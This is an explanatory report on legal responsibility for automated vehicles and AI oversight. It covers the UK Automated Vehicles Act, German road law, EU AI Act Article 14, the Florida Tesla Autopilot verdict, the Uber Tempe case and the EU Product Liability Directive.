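Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person can sit in the driving seat without being legally responsible for the driving. The Act calls her the *user-in-charge* if she is in a position to take the controls while a government-authorised self-driving feature is driving the car. She is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car is driven, such as speeding or going through a red light. Instead, the company behind the feature answers to the regulator, which can fine it or withdraw the authorisation. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

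Her immunity ends when she takes control, or when the car tells her to take over and she lets the time allowed run out. Suppose the car gives her 10 seconds. After 9 seconds she still has immunity, but after 11 prosecutors could charge her for what the car does. Her ability to control the car has hardly changed in those 2 seconds. A grade based on her alertness would change more gradually, but the police would find it much harder to apply.

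The Act requires the car to give a user enough time to prepare to take over and then do it. The car must drive safely in the meantime, and must be able to handle the situation if nobody responds. Takeover tests could help the regulator. If 200 people try a car that allows 10 seconds and 16 need longer, the regulator could ask the company to allow more time and to show what the car does when someone still fails to respond.

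Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on later regulations. As of 2025, the government planned to have it fully in operation in the second half of 2027, so the immunity has probably not protected anyone yet.

Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, which has covered level 3 cars since 2017, someone who switches on a level 3 system is still the driver, even while the car steers itself. She may turn her attention away from the road, but she must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the car signals her to. She must also take over when it should be obvious to her that the system can no longer handle the driving. Since 2021, the law has allowed level 4 vehicles to operate without a driver in approved areas, under a technical supervisor who can switch off the automation remotely.

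| | UK user-in-charge | German level 3 driver |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for driving offences while the system drives? | No | Yes, but may rely on the system within limits |
| When must she take over? | Before the time allowed by the car runs out | When the car asks, or when the need is obvious |
| Who compensates an injured bystander first? | Usually the car's insurer | Usually the insurer of the car's keeper |

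A British court could often settle the question from the car's record of when it asked for help. A German court may also have to decide what the driver should have noticed, which depends on how well an ordinary driver understands the system. Measures of drivers' understanding would therefore be more useful in Germany.

Sever and Contissa (2024), in *Automated driving regulations*, call the move from level 2 to level 3 the most significant step between levels, because the driver can then legally stop watching the road and the manufacturer may become liable. They note that Mercedes said it would accept legal responsibility for accidents directly caused by mistakes its level 3 system makes, but not for those caused by a careless driver.

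*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes a broader choice between direct and indirect control. With *direct control*, the rules specify how far a system depends on a person, for example whether an operator can override it. With *indirect control*, people rely on evidence that the system performs well, such as tests before its release. The UK Act moves from direct towards indirect control, since a car that passes the government's tests does not need constant human supervision. An assessor who graded only the user-in-charge's control would give a low score to an arrangement the law intends.

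### A duty to make oversight possible

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies before anything goes wrong. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The people who do so must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it is going wrong
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
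- ignore, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these duties cover most of what "understanding" and "use" mean in the evaluation cascade, and they also cover authority, which the cascade does not include. But the Act sets no minimum score. Oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, so companies and regulators have to work out what counts as effective oversight.

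A test could help with this. The program that advised Herbert, the executive in Kozlovski's example, would count as high-risk because it assesses job applicants. Suppose 100 recruiters each review 20 of its recommendations, two of which are clearly discriminatory, and 70 recruiters accept both. All the recruiters could reject recommendations, but most did not notice when they should. The company would have good reason to change the program's design, even without a score from 0 to 5.

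Article 14 was due to apply to systems like this from 2 August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

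Article 14 does not apply directly to cars, because the EU has separate laws for approving vehicles. The European Commission must instead take the article's requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws.

### How a Florida jury divided the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S near his home in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour (100 kilometres per hour) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

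Angulo and Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla. They sued McGee separately and settled with him, as Fortune (2025) reported, so he was not a defendant at Tesla's trial. The jury still had to decide how much of the fault was his. According to Exlitem, it first found that Tesla had put a defective product on the market and that the defect was a legal cause of the crash, and then assigned 33 per cent of the fault to Tesla and 67 per cent to McGee.

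Much of the evidence counted against McGee. He told the emergency operator, "Oh my God, I wasn't looking". The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At his speed, that would have given him about 11 seconds. He was also holding down the accelerator, which overrode the car's 45-mile-per-hour limit on that road. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard warned him that cruise control would not brake while he held the accelerator down.

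What he understood is less clear. He testified that he knew he had to drive safely and react to stop signs, but he also said he thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. One rater might give him 4 out of 5 for understanding because he knew that Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, while another might give him 1 because he wrongly expected the car to stop for the kind of obstacle he hit. Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that his carelessness did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025).

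The case against Tesla's design had three parts. Tesla (2025) answered each of them again in a motion after the verdict.

| Alleged fault | Evidence for it | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on unsuitable roads | The manual said its steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, but it worked on this road | Only one car sold in 2019 restricted such features to certain roads |
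| It did not make drivers pay attention | In three months, it locked McGee out 23 times for inattention, and he reset it after 2.5 minutes on average | Checking for hands on the wheel was normal, and only four cars used a camera |
| It did not warn him or brake | The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian | No emergency braking system in 2019 reacted to obstacles outside the lane, and McGee was accelerating |

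The attention check shows that a measure can be accurate but unsuitable. Tesla says the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds, and argues that he was therefore in control and that the check did not cause the crash. But he was looking at the floor, so a grade of control based on contact with the wheel would have been highest when he was least able to avoid the Tahoe. The same data therefore support the plaintiffs' argument that the check measured the wrong thing.

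The plaintiffs also relied on Tesla's public statements. One commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". There is no evidence that McGee saw it, and he did not think claims by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had affected his decision to buy the car. He had probably watched videos about its features, including one of people driving hands-free. In Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), a law professor concludes that the jury seems to have agreed with the arguments about unsuitable roads and attention.

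### What one percentage point costs

The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million. Tesla has to pay only its 33 per cent share, $42.57 million. The jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total is therefore about $243 million.

Tesla argues that it should pay nothing. If it loses on that, it argues that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times its share of the losses, and that the US Constitution caps them at that share.

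| | Share of losses | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury's award | $42.57 million | $200 million | $242.57 million |
| With the limit in Florida law | $42.57 million | $127.71 million | $170.28 million |
| With the limit Tesla sees in the Constitution | $42.57 million | $42.57 million | $85.14 million |

Under Florida's limit, each percentage point of fault would cost Tesla $1.29 million in compensation and up to $3.87 million in punitive damages, for a total of up to $5.16 million. A method for calculating these percentages would therefore have to be very reliable.

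Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, writing in a decision made public on 20 February 2026 that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In a July 2026 brief, Florida's attorney general, supported by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to reverse the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation that supports the appeal, listed it as pending in August 2026.

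Other juries have divided fault differently. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, where the driver had been drinking, the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. In another Florida case, about a crash that killed an 18-year-old driver, Teslarati's *Tesla to pay $10.5M for 1% negligence in 2018 Model S crash* reports that the jury assigned 90 per cent of the fault to the driver, 9 per cent to his father and 1 per cent to Tesla. The facts of the cases differed, so these figures do not show that juries are inconsistent. But juries do not usually explain their percentages, so it is hard to check whether Tesla's 1 per cent should have been 5.

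### The operator in Tempe

Criminal courts do not divide guilt into percentages. In March 2019, a county prosecutor in Arizona decided there was no basis for charging Uber over Elaine Herzberg's death. The prosecutor recommended that the police have an expert determine what the operator would or should have seen from the driver's seat, and when. In August 2020, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

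The expert analysis that the prosecutor wanted is a kind of grade of control, as is the NTSB's later estimate of how long an attentive operator would have had to react. Such evidence matters in a homicide case, because an operator who could not have prevented the death did not cause it by failing to act. It matters less for endangerment, which means recklessly exposing someone to a serious risk, whether or not harm results. Her plea therefore does not establish how much she contributed to the crash.

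The decision about Uber is harder to assess because the prosecutor did not explain it in detail. It came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture. Companies are also difficult to convict. One way to convict a company in Arizona is to prove that a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated an offence. If the managers did not know how poorly the software handled pedestrians, and the engineers did not know how often operators looked away, perhaps neither group had the knowledge that a conviction requires. A high causal share for the company as a whole would not make up for this missing knowledge.

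Nor did a civil jury divide the fault. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter soon after the crash.

### Grades as expert evidence

Before letting a jury hear an expert, a US federal judge asks whether the expert is qualified, whether the method is reliable, and whether the evidence would help the jury. To judge reliability, courts often consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether specialists generally accept it.

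Takeover tests could meet this standard fairly easily, because researchers can repeat them and report how much people's reaction times vary. The evaluation cascade would have more trouble, because nobody has published an error rate for it or measured how well its raters agree. Chockler and Halpern's formula always gives the same answer from the same assumptions, but the two sides usually disagree about those assumptions.

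Still, judges do not require certainty. One of the plaintiffs' experts in the Tesla case, the engineer Alan Moore, said the crash would not have happened if Tesla had locked McGee out for a week each time he ignored its warnings. McGee had already had one lockout on that trip, so he would have either been without Autopilot or learned to pay more attention. Tesla objected that longer lockouts would have changed the timing of all the later ones, so nobody could know whether Autopilot would have been available that night. It also criticised Moore's "empirical study", which consisted of undocumented conversations with other Tesla owners.

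The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida found Tesla's point about timing persuasive, but it let the jury hear Moore's opinion because he had also used the car's records and his engineering experience. It found some of his other opinions unreliable. If a judge can accept informal conversations as support for an opinion, another judge might accept a cascade score from an experienced assessor. The opposing lawyer could then ask why the score was 2 rather than 3, and whether a second assessor had agreed.

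The amount of proof required also differs by type of case. In most civil cases, the plaintiff must show that their account is more likely true than not. Tesla quotes a Florida ruling that plaintiffs lose if the probabilities are "at best evenly balanced". Punitive damages in Florida require clear and convincing evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Suppose 100 drivers repeat a crash in a simulator and 60 of them stop in time. An expert could not conclude from this alone that the real driver could probably have stopped, because the same result could occur if 60 drivers always stop and the other 40 never can, and the real driver might belong to either group. The expert would have to test drivers of similar age, experience and tiredness, or test the driver herself. Even then, a 60 per cent chance that she could have stopped would be far too low for a criminal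 conviction.

The Tesla case is an example of this problem. Tesla commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, or about 7 per cent, thought that the car could drive itself. The survey is useful evidence that Tesla could have foreseen that some buyers would misunderstand Autopilot, but it is very weak evidence about what McGee believed. Douer and Meyer's measure has the same limit.

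### Grades as a test of design

Averages are more useful for judging a product's design, because a regulator or court then wants to know how the product affects its users in general. If 40 per cent of drivers cannot stop in time in conditions the manufacturer should have expected, that is a problem no matter which drivers they are.

Florida courts have two tests for a defective design, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) explains. One is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and whether the product was not reasonably safe without it. A takeover test could provide evidence for both. For the second, an expert could compare a car's original design, which checks for hands on the wheel, with a version that uses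 a camera to track where the driver is looking. If 45 of 50 drivers avoid an obstacle with the camera and only 30 do with the original check, the camera is probably the safer design.

The court would still have to consider the cost of an alternative design and any risks it creates. For instance, the Chamber argues that automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane could have made cars brake for things that were not there and caused rear-end crashes. The expert also has to compare designs that were possible when the manufacturer made the car. Tesla and the Chamber both stress that, under Florida law, a 2019 car is judged by what was known in 2019.

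Regulators have more freedom than courts, because they can set a standard in advance and require new tests after each software update. The experts in Calvert and Zgonnikov's workshop proposed this kind of continuing certification for cars, along with regular assessment of drivers. They also complained about the lack of clear legal guidance on how to assess meaningful human control, and said that different regulators interpreted vague rules in different ways. A shared test would help, provided that regulators published how they chose the pass mark.

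### Grades as a way to divide damages

Converting grades directly into percentages can misstate fault, because the result depends on which causes the assessor lists. Suppose the crash in Key Largo would not have happened if McGee had watched the road, or if Tesla had kept him locked out of Autopilot. Chockler and Halpern's formula then gives McGee and Tesla a score of 1 each, and dividing each score by the total gives 50 per cent each. If the assessor also lists the couple's decision to park there, each of the three shares falls to 33 per cent. This matches the jury's figure for Tesla, but only because the calculation gives the same share to the couple, who had done nothing wrong.

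Degrees of blame are closer to what the jury had to compare, because they include what each party knew. If an assessor gave McGee 0.6 and Tesla 0.3, their shares would be 67 and 33 per cent, as in the verdict. But if another assessor gave McGee the same 0.6 and Tesla 0.4, Tesla's share would rise to 40 per cent. Under Florida's limit on punitive damages, those 7 extra points could cost Tesla about $36 million. Nobody can estimate a company's degree of blame precisely enough to justify that difference.

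Cascade scores are even less suitable, because they do not measure how badly anyone behaved. A company that sells a car with a fault its engineers fully understand would score higher for understanding than one whose engineers missed the fault, but the first company should pay more. The philosophical objections to equating control with responsibility apply here too.

The grades would be more useful as a list of questions for the jury. Before agreeing on the percentages, jurors could decide separately how much each party knew, what each could have done, and whether each had a duty to do it. A judge reviewing a verdict of 33 per cent could then see what the jury had based it on, though the figure would still not be exact.

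### When the injured person does not need a percentage

In Germany, the keeper of a car is generally liable to people it injures even if the keeper was not at fault (strict liability), up to €10 million for deaths and injuries if automation was driving. An injured pedestrian does not have to prove how much control anyone had. Control matters more when several vehicles are involved, because courts then divide the cost between their keepers mainly by how far each side caused the damage.

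Strict liability does not always remove the need to divide fault by percentage. One claim against Tesla was for strict product liability, which did not require the plaintiffs to show that Tesla designed the car carelessly, but the jury still divided the fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats bystanders differently. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. The directive explicitly counts software as a product. Member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that companies sell or put into service after that date. Earlier products, including cars already on the road, remain under the 1985 rules.

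Suppose a defective car and its distracted driver together cause a bystander €1 million in losses, and a court considers the driver 67 per cent at fault.

| | Manufacturer owes the bystander | If the driver has no money |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | €330,000 | The bystander loses €670,000 |
| New EU directive | €1 million | The bystander still receives €1 million from the manufacturer |

The manufacturer can then try to recover part of the money from the driver under national law. The division of fault affects the injured person's claim only if that person was also at fault. If McGee had been injured and sued Tesla under the directive, the court could have reduced or refused his compensation.

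Grades could still be relevant to whether the product was defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, considering how they can reasonably be expected to use it. If tests show that most drivers stop watching the road after an hour, a manufacturer could not easily argue that it had expected constant attention.

The person who needs these tests often lacks the data to run them. In the Tesla case, according to Electrek, the company had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist. An independent researcher recovered the data, and the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025. Under the directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has presented a plausible claim. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer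 proves otherwise.
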